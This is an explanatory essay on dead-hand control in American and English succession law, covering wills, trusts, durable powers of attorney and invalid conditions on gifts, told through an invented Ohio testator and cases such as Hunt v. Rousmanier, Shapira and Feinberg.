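# Dead-hand control in trusts and wills: how long instructions govern, who may change them, and what this implies for AI agents

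## How a dead person's instructions come to bind the living

Dead-hand control is control over property or people by the instructions of someone who has died. It is an ordinary part of the law of wills and trusts, and it can be hard to override. In *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, Lam (2019) gives the example of Paul Smith's College in New York. When the college was facing insolvency, the philanthropist Joan Weill offered it $20 million on condition that it add her name to its own. The bequest that had given the college its land decades earlier fixed the name, and the courts refused to allow the change. Lam estimates that trillions of dollars of American wealth serve dead people's wishes, and describes three main devices: the conditional bequest (a gift by will that carries conditions), the dynasty trust, which can keep a fortune in one family indefinitely, and the charitable trust.

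The phrase "dead hand" translates *mortmain*, from the Latin *mortua manus*, and began as a complaint about the medieval church. Under English feudal law, a lord collected payments when a tenant died and an heir took over, and got the land back if there was no heir (an escheat). An abbey never died, so these payments ended once it owned the land. In the preamble to the Statute of Mortmain of 1279, translated in *Edward I*, the king complained that churchmen had kept buying land and accepting it as gifts, so that services meant for the kingdom's defence went unpaid and lords lost their escheats. The statute's closing lines, in the Internet Medieval Source Book, provide for the king to take such land and grant it to tenants who would perform the services. Historians still disagree about the king's motives; *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents* (2012) treats the statute as the climax of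 decades of anxiety among landlords. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Mortmain*, in the 1797 edition, traced the name to lands that had become "perpetually inherent in one dead hand". That hand belonged to an abbey, which could not die, whereas lawyers now use the phrase for nearly the opposite case, an owner who has died but whose terms still hold.

### Wills, executors and probate

Take an invented testator, Edith Pardee, a widow in Ohio. Her will has three clauses:

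> 1. I leave my savings to my brother Carl as trustee. Carl is to pay the income to my son Walt, provided Walt marries within our church, then to Walt's children, and so on down the family for as long as it lasts.
> 2. I leave $200,000 to the town bank as trustee, to run a free evening class in bookkeeping at the library, forever.
> 3. I name my niece Ruth as executor. She is to burn my letters unread.

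A will directs what happens to its maker's property at death and has no effect until then. Pardee can revoke hers at any time and for any reason, so Walt has only what Sitkoff (2018), in *Freedom of Disposition in American Succession Law*, calls a "mere expectancy". At least half of Americans never make a will. State intestacy rules divide their property according to a legislature's guess at what a typical person would have wanted.

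The traditional formalities require a will to be in writing, signed by the testator, and witnessed by at least two people. They are strict because by the time anyone argues about whether Pardee really signed, or was in her right mind, or meant her son when she wrote "Walt", the one person who could settle the matter is dead. The legal historian John Langbein called this a "worst evidence" rule of procedure. Strictness keeps out forgeries, but it also defeats some genuine wills over a missing signature. By Sitkoff's count, eleven states now let a court excuse such a defect if clear and convincing evidence shows that the document was meant as a will. Anyone who has to interpret a dead person's instructions faces the same difficulty, because they can't ask what the person meant.

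Probate is the court process that accepts a will as genuine and supervises what follows. *Baldwin et al. v. Wylie*, an old appeal from a probate court, states that a will has no effect until the proper court has admitted it. Ruth, as executor, then collects Pardee's property, pays the debts and taxes, and gives what remains to the people the will names. Her power comes from being executor, not from being a relative. In *Baldwin*, a widow who was also the executor signed a power of attorney over estate funds in her own name, as widow, and the court held that it carried no authority.

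Some provisions in a will make no gift. *Estate Planning*, a textbook chapter, lists burial instructions among a will's usual contents, alongside the revocation of earlier wills, the payment of debts and the gifts themselves. Pardee's order about the letters is also such a provision, since it names a task but no recipient.

An executor's work normally finishes within a year or two, when the estate closes. A will by itself is therefore poorly suited to governing a family over decades, and someone who wants to do that needs a trust.

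### Trusts, private and charitable

A trust splits ownership between a trustee and the beneficiaries. The settlor (here Pardee) transfers legal title to the trustee (Carl). The brokerage account is put in Carl's name, banks and buyers deal with him as the owner, and he can sell the shares and reinvest the money. The beneficiaries hold equitable title, which gives them the benefit of the property and the right to hold Carl to account. A settlor can create a trust by will, as Pardee does, or while still alive.

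Sitkoff divides the trustee's job into custody, administration, investment and distribution. Modern trustees have broad powers in all of these, and the main safeguard is fiduciary duty, which requires Carl to act solely in the beneficiaries' interests and with the care of a prudent person. If Carl breaches those duties, Walt can sue to make him compensate the fund for its loss. Walt can also make Carl give up any profit from the breach, even if it exceeds the fund's loss, so Carl does not profit from cheating even when the fund loses nothing. A settlor can also leave some decisions to the trustee. Pardee could have told Carl to pay Walt whatever seemed sensible as Walt's life went on, which would have given her less control and Carl more discretion.

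Who is the trustee really working for? Traditional doctrine gives the beneficiaries the right to sue and gives the settlor none, which suggests one answer. Sitkoff argues for the other. American beneficiaries cannot easily remove a trustee or rewrite the terms, and judges read those terms by looking for the settlor's intention, so in many respects the settlor is the trustee's "primary principal". (That is the economist's sense of the word. In law a trustee is not the settlor's agent, and the difference matters a good deal below.)

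Trusts have also become a more common way to leave property than wills. More American wealth now passes through life insurance, retirement accounts and revocable trusts than through probate. The settlor of a revocable trust controls it for life and can cancel it at any time. No one else has that power, so the instructions become binding when the settlor dies.

Pardee's first clause creates a private trust, which exists for particular people. The law generally requires those people to be identifiable, now or within some limited time, because a trust that nobody can enforce is hardly an obligation. Her second clause creates a charitable trust, which serves a purpose such as education, religion, health or the relief of poverty. The people who will benefit are an open-ended group, in this case anyone who uses the library.

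According to Brody's *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* (2004), the state attorney general has traditionally been almost the only person who could sue to make a trustee follow the terms of a charitable trust. Donors and their heirs generally could not sue, because a gift, once made, is no longer the donor's property. In practice, enforcement therefore depends on a public official's interest and budget. Sitkoff notes that recent reforms let the settlor of a charitable trust sue as well, though this is little use to a settlor who made the trust by will. Charitable trusts are weakly enforced, but courts will often honour their terms forever. Brody finds that courts now apply much the same rules when a donor gives money with restrictions to a charity that is a corporation, such as a university or a museum.

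### Why an agent's authority is different

A simpler way to have someone act on instructions is agency, in which a principal authorises an agent to act under the principal's control, for example by selling a house or running a bank account. If Pardee wanted Carl to send Walt money every month, she could keep her savings in her own name and sign a power of attorney, a written grant of authority to act for her. This would work about as well as a trust while she was alive and well, but it would stop working when she died.

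The classic explanation is in *Hunt v. Rousmanier*, an 1823 U.S. Supreme Court decision. According to the Court, Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt in January 1820 and, as security, gave him a power of attorney to sell Rousmanier's interest in the *Nereus*, a brig then at sea. After Rousmanier died, Hunt tried to rely on the power.

Chief Justice John Marshall held that the power ended when Rousmanier died, even though Rousmanier could not have revoked it while alive. An agent can act only because the principal can. Hunt's document authorised him to sign a bill of sale in Rousmanier's name, and because a dead man cannot sell a ship, a conveyance in his name would be "a manifest absurdity". The Court did leave Hunt a chance of relief on another ground, that both men had misunderstood what the document would do. Three years later, in *Turner v. Child*, where a man had gone on collecting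 debts for Francis Child after Child's death, a North Carolina judge also concluded that a power to represent someone lasts only while there is someone to represent.

Marshall anticipated the objection that executors routinely sell dead people's property under powers the dead gave them. He answered that a will is itself a conveyance, meant to operate after death, so someone who buys from an executor gets title under the will, not from a dead person's continuing consent. Similarly, when an owner hands over property along with the power to deal with it, the recipient acts in their own name, as owner, within whatever limits the transfer set.

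As trustee, Carl signs as the owner of the savings, and nothing Carl does depends on Pardee still being able to make decisions. Her instructions are now the terms on which Carl holds the property, and living people can enforce them in court. The trust differs from the power of attorney because it transferred property on those terms, while the power of attorney only lent Carl an authority that Pardee no longer has. This would be true even if she had written the same sentence in both documents, however firmly she expressed herself and however much she trusted Carl. The basic distinction holds, although agency law has exceptions and statutes have changed what happens when a principal loses capacity.

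It also helps explain why a founder can tie up a personal fortune for centuries but cannot leave binding orders about a business, for example that it must always manufacture in the founder's home town. Lam finds this contrast odd, but slightly overstates it. A founder who transfers the controlling shares to a trust can influence the business indirectly. Brody mentions the well-known case of the Hershey Trust, which held a controlling interest in the Hershey chocolate company. But a founder who has transferred nothing cannot go on giving orders.

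Pardee's letters are an awkward case. Ruth has authority because the will names her and the court appoints her. But the clause doesn't leave the letters to anyone, so if Ruth puts them in her attic instead, it is hard to say who would have a loss to sue over.

### Freedom of disposition

American law gives owners a "nearly unrestricted right to dispose of their property as they please", according to the Restatement (Third) of Property, an influential summary of the law for judges and lawyers (quoted in Bennardo 2025). Under the Restatement, courts have no general authority to ask whether a donor's choices were wise or fair. Sitkoff calls this principle, known as freedom of disposition, the organizing principle of the field, one that permits dead-hand control to a degree unique among modern legal systems.

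The spendthrift trust shows most clearly how far the principle favors the donor. Its beneficiary cannot sell the right to future payments, and the beneficiary's creditors cannot seize it. In 1909 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court wrote that the policy of allowing this "has regard solely to the rights of the donor", rather than to protecting people who are bad with money.

The law still limits what a will can do. Creditors are paid first, large estates pay tax, and in nearly every state a surviving spouse can claim a share regardless of the will, typically a third where the couple did not already own their earnings jointly. Children have no such claim, apart from a narrow exception in Louisiana, so Pardee could have disinherited Walt entirely. In other common-law countries, including England, a court may override a will to provide for a child or other dependant. Civil-law countries such as France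 go further and reserve a fixed fraction of the estate for the children.

The freedom to decide who inherits is also newer than the language of natural right might suggest. English landowners got a statutory power to leave land by will only in 1540, and by Lam's account that power covered two-thirds of an estate.

### Three questions about any instruction

Freedom of disposition explains why a court would give any effect to Pardee's instructions, but not how far it will go. To determine that, one has to ask whether anyone will enforce each clause, for how long, and who may change it.

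Courts might not enforce two of the three instructions. Judges have upheld some conditions about marriage and struck down others, so Walt's income may or may not depend on whom he marries. The order to burn the letters is even less certain to be enforced, because a court would have to help destroy property, while the law of wills usually deals with passing it on. The bookkeeping class doesn't raise this problem, because teaching is one of the most well-established charitable purposes.

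The clauses last for very different lengths of time. Ruth can carry out hers in ten minutes with a fireplace, while the class can in theory continue forever. The family trust's duration is the contested one. The old rule against perpetuities limited private arrangements like it to roughly a century, but most states, including Ohio, have since loosened or abandoned that limit, so Pardee's great-great-grandchildren may still be subject to her terms.

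The longer an instruction lasts, the more it matters who can revise it. Suppose that in forty years nobody in the town wants to learn bookkeeping, or that Carl's successor finds the family trust's terms ruinous in an economy Pardee didn't foresee. A court has some power to adjust the charitable purpose through cy-près and the family trust through equitable deviation, and in each case the judge will begin by asking what Pardee was trying to do. Pardee could also have named a living person to make such changes without going to court, but her will names no one. The instruction to burn her letters can't be revised once Ruth has carried it out, so anyone who thinks Pardee was wrong has to object before then.

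## When an agent's authority ends: death, incapacity, absence and the durable power of attorney

Pardee's will covers what happens after she dies. Suppose she also signs a power of attorney so that, while she is alive, her brother Carl can pay her bills and sell her car when she can't. Her death will end Carl's authority under this document, for the reason Chief Justice Marshall gave in *Hunt*. But Carl may not hear of her death for some days, and Pardee may have a stroke or disappear well before she dies. Over the past century, American law has changed how it treats all these cases, mostly by letting the agent keep acting for longer.

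### Why an agent needs a principal who can object

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) includes the principal's control in its definition of agency, and that control lasts as long as the relationship. Pardee can tell Carl to stop paying the gardener, and he must comply. She can go through the bank statements and ask about a withdrawal. She can also dismiss him at any time, even if she promised not to, because a principal's revocation takes effect despite any agreement with the agent.

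A power of attorney can be short because the principal is there to fill gaps and notice mistakes. A form that gives Carl authority over "banking" need not say which bills to pay first, since Pardee can tell him. If his authority continued once she was dead or unconscious, nobody would fill those gaps, and he would have far more discretion than she may have meant to grant. Under the basic rule, Carl's authority therefore depends on Pardee's capacity when he acts, not when she signed. If Pardee lacked the capacity to sell the car herself in June, an ordinary power that she signed in March would not let Carl sell it for her then.

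Authority can also end while the principal is well. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. If Pardee told Carl to sell the car because she was moving to a nursing home but then cancelled the move, he should call her before selling it.

### Deaths that nobody knew about

The common law applied this logic even when it hurt innocent people. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, Hartwig held a valid power of attorney from Weber and used it in a dealing with Bridgman after Weber had died. Bridgman had no notice of the death, but the court held that the act was void and that Weber's estate owed nothing on it.

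The rule makes some sense if authority comes from the principal, because a stranger's ignorance of the death can't create authority and the heirs never chose the agent. But Bridgman had no practical way to learn of the death, whereas Weber had chosen to give Hartwig a signed document. An older treatise chapter, *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, reports that several courts objected to this hardship and required notice of the death, unless the agent had to act in the principal's own name. The American Law Institute's previous Restatement nevertheless kept the strict rule, with a few exceptions. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, a 1983 article, quotes the Restatement's text, under which death ended the agent's authority "without notice to him" and incapacity had the same effect while it lasted.

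The third Restatement reversed this. Death still ends the agent's authority, but only when the agent has notice of it, and against a buyer only when the buyer has notice too. Incapacity ends authority only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it, so one afternoon of confusion does not end Carl's authority. A buyer may also be able to rely on apparent authority, which lasts as long as it is reasonable to believe, from what the principal said or did, that the agent still has permission.

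Most states have also enacted some version of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute. Under it, when an agent or other person acts in good faith and without "actual knowledge" that the power has ended, what they do still binds the principal and whoever inherits from her. Good faith means "honesty in fact". California's rule, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, depends on what the person who dealt with the agent knew.

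A careless agent can have notice of a fact without actual knowledge of it, because in the Restatement's usage a person has notice of facts that he has reason to know. Suppose a hospital has left Carl four urgent voicemails and he hasn't played them. He arguably has notice that something has happened to his sister, but he has no actual knowledge of her death. An agent who avoided the voicemails on purpose, to complete a sale first, would struggle to show good faith under the statute.

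These rules move the risk from the buyer to the heirs. Most legislatures consider this right, and heirs usually lose little because the estate receives the price of whatever the agent sold. They are worse off if the price was poor or if one of them wanted the property itself.

### Finishing before the principal dies

The protection for agents who don't know the principal has died doesn't help an agent who does know and wants to finish something the principal asked for. Eugene Capuzzi, a Michigan doctor, owned shares in a partnership that owned a racetrack, and his will divided them equally among his three children. A few days before he died, he told his son Michael, who held his power of attorney, to transfer the shares to the two sons. This would leave his estranged daughter, Christina, with none of the shares. Michael gave the partnership the order on August 10, 1998, and again on August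 11. Capuzzi died on August 14. On August 19 the partnership replied that the death had revoked the power of attorney, so it could not complete the transfer.

The probate court ruled for the sons, and the court of appeals ruled for Christina. In *In re Estate of Eugene T. Capuzzi, M.D.* (2004), the Michigan Supreme Court reinstated the probate court's result. Michael needed authority when he gave the order, and he had it then. He had nothing left to do, so the partnership's delay did not undo the order. The court also said that if an agent is partway through a transaction when the principal dies, the transaction stops, "regardless of the principal's previously stated wishes". If the partnership had required one more form to confirm Michael's authority, and his father had died before Michael supplied it, the partnership would not have had to act on the order.

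Justice Young agreed that the sons should win, but on narrower grounds. The partnership's manager had sworn that it normally transferred shares on the basis of a letter or a telephone call, and Christina had not disputed this. Young worried that the majority's wording would lead people to think a bank or hospital must obey anyone who presents a power of attorney, when it is entitled to check.

So Christina's inheritance depended on a racetrack's paperwork. That is an arbitrary way to find out what Capuzzi wanted, since his wife gave evidence of his wishes and nobody suggested he had wavered. It makes more sense as a test of Michael's authority. Michael could act on Capuzzi's wishes only while Capuzzi was alive, and for them to take effect after his death, Capuzzi needed to change his will.

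### Powers that secure a debt

Marshall allowed one exception in *Hunt*, for a power "coupled with an interest". He required the holder to own an interest in the thing itself, not just a claim on the money from selling it. Hunt had no share in the *Nereus*, so the exception did not apply to him.

The modern exception is wider. The American Law Institute describes a "power given as security", which someone may hold to protect a property right or to secure the performance of a duty, such as repaying a loan. The power survives its creator's death if the duty does. Under this definition, Hunt would probably have kept his power to sell, since a debt normally outlives the debtor. The usual example today is a lender's power to sell collateral.

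Such a lender acts for its own benefit and doesn't need the borrower's supervision, so the borrower's death makes little difference. The Uniform Act excludes these powers for much the same reason. Pardee can't bring Carl within the exception by writing "irrevocable" on her form, because he is supposed to use the power for her benefit.

### The durable power of attorney

Incapacity caused more trouble than death, because an executor takes over when someone dies. A person who loses capacity may live for another ten years, with rent and nursing bills to pay, but the common law ended the agent's authority as soon as the person lost capacity. The family then had to go to the expense of asking a court to appoint a guardian.

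Virginia was the first state to change this. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the continuation of certain agency powers* (1954) let a power continue through incapacity if it contained the words "shall not terminate on disability of the principal" or others showing the same intention. A guardian appointed later could still revoke the power, as the principal could have done. In *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, Hook and Johnson (2009) trace the idea into two model statutes, from 1969 and 1979, and then into the law of all fifty states and the District of Columbia.

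The 2006 Uniform Act reversed both of Virginia's original choices. A power is now durable unless the document expressly states that incapacity ends it, on the assumption that most people sign one to avoid guardianship. If a court later appoints a guardian or conservator (a manager of the person's property), the agent keeps his authority unless the court limits or ends it. The agent must account to the new appointee, but the appointee can't dismiss him on their own.

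A power of attorney also doesn't lapse through the passage of time alone unless the document sets an end date, so Carl could use a form that Pardee signed twenty years ago and never mentioned again. This is convenient for business because a bank doesn't have to wonder whether a form is too old. But an instruction can then stay in force long after the person who gave it has stopped thinking about it, with the changed-circumstances rule as one of the few limits on it.

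People who don't want to give anyone immediate authority over their money can sign a "springing" power, which starts only on a future event such as incapacity. The difficulty is proving that the event has happened. Pardee may name someone to certify it, and the Uniform Act gives that person access to her medical information for that purpose. If she names nobody, or the person she named won't do it, a doctor may decide, and some states also allow psychologists to. In a survey for the drafters of the Act, 61% of responding lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers, and 23% said their clients preferred springing ones. The drafters made powers take effect immediately by default, reasoning that anyone Pardee would trust with her money when she is incapacitated should be trustworthy enough to hold the power now.

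Durability doesn't fit the theory of agency very well, since an incapacitated principal can't instruct, question or dismiss anyone. The Uniform Act therefore imposes duties on the agent and lets other people check on him. Carl must follow Pardee's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise serve her best interest. Unless the power of attorney says otherwise, he must also keep records and try to preserve her estate plan, for example by not selling something she has left to a niece in her will if other money will cover her bills. Her relatives, her carer or a government agency can ask a court to review what he has done.

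The statutes don't extend the same arrangement past death. While Pardee is incapacitated, she still owns her property and needs someone to pay for her care. When she dies, the property passes to other people, subject to her debts, and those people and her creditors need someone who owes duties to them.

### Lasting powers in England and Wales

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a lasting power of attorney has no effect until the donor (the English term for the principal) or the attorney registers it with the Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency. An attorney may use a power over property and finances while the donor still has capacity, if the donor allows it, but may use a power over health and welfare only once the donor has lost capacity. Attorneys must act in the donor's best interests, and must consider the donor's past and present wishes when deciding what those interests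 are. An American agent under the Uniform Act instead follows the principal's known expectations and, where those are not known, acts in the principal's best interests.

The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) counts 10.6 million registered powers in England and Wales. If someone loses capacity without having made one, the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy, who must report to the agency every year. There were 64,456 deputyships at the end of March 2026. Attorneys file no annual report, so the agency depends largely on someone raising a concern.

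People raised 13,183 concerns that year about attorneys, deputies and guardians together. The agency accepted 3,645 for investigation. Of the investigations it closed, 13% led to action in the Court of Protection and 82% needed nothing further because the inquiry had resolved the problem or found no evidence of one. The average investigation took 198 working days against a target of 70. That delay matters especially because the agency's oversight ends when the donor dies, and many donors are old and ill. According to the Office of the Public Guardian's *Investigations at OPG* (2026), the agency cannot recover money, and only the court can remove an attorney.

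### How often agents abuse their powers

No reliable data exist on the extent of abuse of older adults by surrogate decision makers, such as agents under a power of attorney, in the United States, according to *Abuse of Vulnerable Older Adults by Designated Surrogate Decision Makers* (Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues, 2020). The study used over 400 confirmed cases of abuse of people aged 65 and over, collected from adult protective services in six counties. In 47% of the cases, the abuser held, or claimed to hold, formal authority to decide for the victim, most often a power of attorney. The cases show that such abuse happens, but they can't be used to estimate the risk of signing a power of attorney, because the study didn't count agents who behaved well.

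An Australian survey points the other way. *Elder abuse in Australia*, published in 2022 by the Australian Institute of Family Studies, draws on interviews with 7,000 people aged 65 and over who lived outside residential care. Among those with an active enduring power (the Australian equivalent of a durable power), 13% reported some form of abuse, compared with 17% of those without one. This difference doesn't establish that powers of attorney protect people. Poorer respondents were less likely to have one, which may account for some of the difference. The survey is also unlikely to include people whose dementia is severe enough for the agent to be in full control.

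Interviews give a better idea of how abuse happens. Crittenden, Bobitt and colleagues (2023), in *Power of Attorney Factors and Conditions Influencing Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, spoke to 31 members of 24 American families that had experienced it. Interviewees described lawyers with conflicts of interest and secrecy around the power of attorney. Secrecy plausibly makes abuse easier, since a principal who can no longer read a bank statement needs someone else to read it.

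Legislatures have tried to deal with this without making the powers useless. Under the Uniform Act, an agent can make gifts or change who inherits only if the principal expressly grants those powers. An agent who breaks the rules must restore the lost value. But ordinary relatives cannot demand the accounts without going to court, because the drafters wanted to protect the principal's financial privacy. Virginia lets relatives and carers who believe in good faith that the principal is incapacitated ask the agent directly for up to five years of records. The form can waive this right, but for powers created from July 1, 2026, the Virginia General Assembly's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act; agent's duty of disclosure* (2026) makes such a waiver valid only if the principal specifically signed or initialled it, or had a disinterested person do so.

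### Missing principals

During the Second World War, many families did not know whether a missing serviceman was alive or dead, and under the strict common-law rule no buyer could safely deal with his agent. The Michigan Legislature's *Principal and Agent Relationship* (1943) solved this problem by statute. If a principal serving overseas dies, the agency continues for anyone who acts in good faith without actual knowledge or notice of the death, and the agent's acts bind the heirs. A military report of "missing" or "missing in action" does not count as notice. The agent can swear an affidavit that they did not know of the death, which is conclusive unless there was fraud, so a buyer can rely on it. Michigan still has this law.

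The Uniform Act covers civilians by defining "incapacity" unusually broadly, to include being missing, detained, or outside the United States and unable to return. A durable power therefore continues when the principal disappears, and a power that springs on incapacity can start once someone certifies the absence. If the principal named nobody to do this, a lawyer, a judge or a suitable official can. Hook and Johnson explain that Virginia left detained people out of its version because state law already let prisoners keep control of their property.

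Without a power of attorney, the family has to go to court. American courts can appoint a conservator for a missing person's property. In England and Wales, the High Court can appoint a guardian under the Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017, normally after 90 days' absence. The Office of the Public Guardian supervised only seven such orders in 2025 to 2026.

Eventually the law has to treat a missing person as dead so that heirs can inherit. Traditionally, it presumes death after seven years without news, though some American states have shortened this to five. In England and Wales, the High Court can declare a person dead after seven years, or sooner if it is satisfied that the person has died. An agent who learns of such a ruling can hardly still claim to be unaware of the death.

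### A worked example

Suppose Pardee's power of attorney is durable and her state follows the Uniform Act. Carl is travelling when she dies, and the hospital reaches only her niece Ruth.

| Day | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pardee has a stroke and loses capacity | Carl's acts continue to bind her |
| 30 | Pardee dies | The power ends, except as to people who act in good faith without knowing |
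| 32 | Carl, unaware, sells her car to an unaware buyer | The sale binds the estate |
| 35 | Carl hears the news | Carl must stop using the power |
| 60 | The court appoints Ruth executor | Ruth acts for the estate |

The day 32 sale would have been void under *Weber*, and Ruth could have demanded the car back. Under the Uniform Act, the buyer keeps the car and the estate gets the money. But Carl's ignorance of the death preserves only the authority he had before it. If he had used the power on day 32 to give himself the car, the gift would have failed, as it would have on day 2, because the Act by default bars an agent who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant from using the power to give himself her property.

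If the buyer had read Pardee's obituary on day 31, the American Law Institute's rule would let the estate resist the sale, even though Carl didn't know she had died. Suppose instead that Carl knows she is dead when he sells her piano on day 36, but the buyer doesn't. According to the official comment on the Uniform Act, the sale still binds the estate. But Carl has acted outside his authority, and Ruth can make him pay for any loss.

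Unfinished transactions are harder to handle. If Carl signed a contract on day 32 to sell Pardee's house, with the deed due on day 45, the contract binds the estate, but Carl can't sign the deed. The buyer has to wait for Ruth to sign it.

Between days 35 and 60, there may be nobody with authority to act. Carl has lost his, and the court hasn't yet given Ruth hers. If a pipe bursts on day 40, someone needs to call a plumber. The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute that some states have adopted, helps by extending an executor's powers back to cover the executor's earlier acts that benefited the estate. Ruth may also ratify what someone else did, if an executor could properly have done it. The gap is narrower in England because an executor's authority comes from the will and begins at death, and the court's grant of probate proves that authority.

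Once Ruth is in office, she can ask Carl for his records, and he has 30 days to produce them or explain why he needs 30 more. He also has to turn over the money from the car. Some months later, once the debts are paid, Ruth will transfer Pardee's savings back to Carl, this time as trustee under the will.

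## Conditions the dead may not attach to gifts

Once Carl receives Pardee's savings as trustee, he has to decide whether to pay Walt the income. The will gives it to Walt "provided Walt marries within our church". Suppose Walt is thirty-four and single, and his girlfriend belongs to a different church. Carl needs to know what the clause requires of Walt and whether an Ohio court would enforce it.

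### How a conditional gift works

A beneficiary must meet a condition precedent before receiving a gift, while a condition subsequent ends a gift the beneficiary already has. Lorenz's *Reaching from the Grave* gives the example of a nephew who receives $50,000 only if he has finished college by the time the testator dies, which is a condition precedent. The condition is subsequent if he receives the money at the death but forfeits it unless he has a degree by thirty. Either kind may come with a gift over, a clause naming who takes the property if the first gift fails.

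Pardee's wording could be either kind. Walt may get nothing until he has a suitable wedding, or he may get the income now and lose it if he marries outside the church. She also left no gift over, meaning she named no one to take the income if Walt disobeys. She used "then to Walt's children" only to name who comes after him. Some older courts treated a condition with no gift over as *in terrorem*, a bare threat they did not have to enforce.

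Courts are reluctant to take away what someone already owns. The Illinois Supreme Court has described its own 1857 case in which a father left property to his four children, on condition that any who married before twenty-one would get one dollar instead. His daughter Eliza married four months too early. Her brother, the executor, knew about the condition but didn't tell her, then claimed that she had forfeited her share. The court considered the age limit lawful but let Eliza keep the property because nobody had told her about the condition.

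### Which conditions courts refuse

*Spence Estate (Re)* (Cronk, 2016), an Ontario Court of Appeal judgment, lists conditions that Canadian courts have held void. These include conditions that restrain marriage, separate a couple, disinherit a child for living with a named parent, penalise a change of religion, or encourage a crime. American courts apply a similar list with more exceptions.

Courts usually refuse to enforce conditions that reward divorce, but they may uphold one if the couple had already separated. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a will that kept land in trust for a son until he became "sole and unmarried". He and his wife had already separated and were suing each other for divorce when his father wrote the will. In 1975 the same court refused to enforce a mother's trust that would release property to her son only if his wife died first or the couple divorced and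 stayed divorced for two years. The son and his wife were not separated, and the court concluded that his mother meant to keep the property from him for as long as he stayed with his wife.

A condition that someone never marry is generally void, at least for a first marriage. A condition that rules out only some marriages is usually valid if it leaves a reasonable choice, so a donor may exclude one named suitor. Donors may also support someone until marriage, and the California statute that voids restraints on marriage makes an exception for such gifts (quoted in Signature Resolution, 2026). A husband may provide that his widow's income ends if she remarries. Lorenz quotes "an element of possessiveness" as one official explanation for this rule.

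The law originally protected marriage out of concern for the size of the population. Roman law encouraged marriage partly to fill the army, and American judges still made the population argument in the nineteenth century. Scalise argues in *Public Policy and Antisocial Testators* that the old reasons no longer justify the rule and that courts should enforce many of the conditions they now refuse. But people who don't care about the birth rate may still think that choosing a spouse is too important a decision for a dead relative to influence with an inheritance.

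American authorities disagree most about religion. Hughes Hubbard's *Say a Little Prayer for Your Beneficiaries* quotes an older court that found the terms of a religious bequest "exacting, unkind and unnecessary" but not unlawful. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Property (1983) took much the same view. But under its Restatement (Third) of Trusts (2003), a trust generally may not put financial pressure on a beneficiary's future religious choices.

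Courts do not void a condition just because it is capricious. The Ontario court quoted with approval an earlier statement that people may leave their property in "an absurd or capricious manner" once they have met their legal obligations to dependants. Judges are less tolerant of instructions that would destroy the property.

### Balancing, and who sets the weights

Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts makes a trust term invalid if it is contrary to public policy. The commentary's test is to weigh the settlor's freedom to dispose of property against other social values, including the effect of dead-hand control on other people's conduct and personal freedom. A term is invalid if it seriously interferes with a beneficiary's freedom to marry or divorce.

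One of the Restatement's illustrations is close to Walt's case. An aunt leaves property in trust for her nephew until he turns thirty, when he receives all of it. If he marries someone who is not of "R Religion" before then, his rights end and a college takes the property. The Restatement treats the marriage condition as void. By similar reasoning, a trust may pay for a beneficiary's training in a particular career but may not end her benefits if she leaves that career, because she might stay in an unsuitable job for the money.

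The usual objection is that the test doesn't specify how much weight a judge should give each value. Begleiter (2024), in *Taming the "Unruly Horse" of Public Policy in Wills and Trusts*, notes that such disputes were so rare that courts usually just stated the rules without examining where public policy comes from. The title refers to an English judge's 1824 warning that public policy is a horse that can carry its rider anywhere. If judges may consult their own sense of what society values, a testator can't predict which clauses courts will enforce.

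I think this objection is sound, but it also applies to the older law, because a judge who decides whether a restraint leaves a "reasonable" choice of spouse is making a value judgment. The Restatement (Third) is more predictable than the older law on conditions against marrying outside a faith, since its illustration treats them as invalid.

### Marrying within the faith: *Shapira* and *Feinberg*

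In *Shapira v. Union National Bank* (1974), Judge Henderson of an Ohio trial court upheld a clause much like Pardee's. David Shapira, a doctor, left his property equally to his three children. His son Daniel would receive his share only if, at his father's death or within seven years after it, he was married to "a Jewish girl whose both parents were Jewish". Otherwise the share would go to the State of Israel. Daniel was twenty-one, single and a student at Youngstown State University.

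Daniel argued that the Constitution protected his right to marry, and that a court would violate that right by enforcing the clause. He relied on *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the 1948 decision that stopped state courts from enforcing private agreements to keep Black buyers out of a neighbourhood. Henderson replied that the court was being asked only to enforce a limit on Daniel's inheritance, not to stop him from marrying anyone, and that his father could have left him nothing.

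Daniel also argued that the clause left him too few women to choose from. In 1854 a Virginia court had voided a condition that a niece remain a Quaker, because her neighbourhood had only five or six unmarried Quaker men. Henderson answered that planes, freeways and telephones let Daniel look beyond his own county, and that seven years gave him plenty of time to think. The gift over to Israel also counted in the clause's favour, because it suggested that Shapira wanted to support the Jewish faith, through his sons if possible, and not merely to punish a disobedient son.

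This helps Pardee less than it first appears to. Henderson declined to follow an earlier Ohio case that had struck down a condition against marrying outside the Protestant faith, partly because the will in that case had no gift over, and Pardee's will has none either.

The Illinois case concerned the trust of Max Feinberg, who died in 1986. The trust provided for his wife, Erla, and then for his descendants, but any descendant who married a non-Jew would be "deemed deceased" unless the spouse converted within a year. Max also gave Erla a power of appointment, which let her change how the family would share the property. In 1997 she used it to direct that, at her death, $250,000 go to each of her two children and to each grandchild whom Max's clause did not exclude. When she died in 2003, all five grandchildren had married and only one qualified, and Michele, one of the other four, sued.

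Cunningham's opinion for the appellate court in *In re Estate of Feinberg* (2008) struck down the clause because its clear intent was to influence whom the grandchildren married. Greiman dissented, seeing the clause as an attempt to preserve a 4,000-year-old heritage. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appellate court in 2009.

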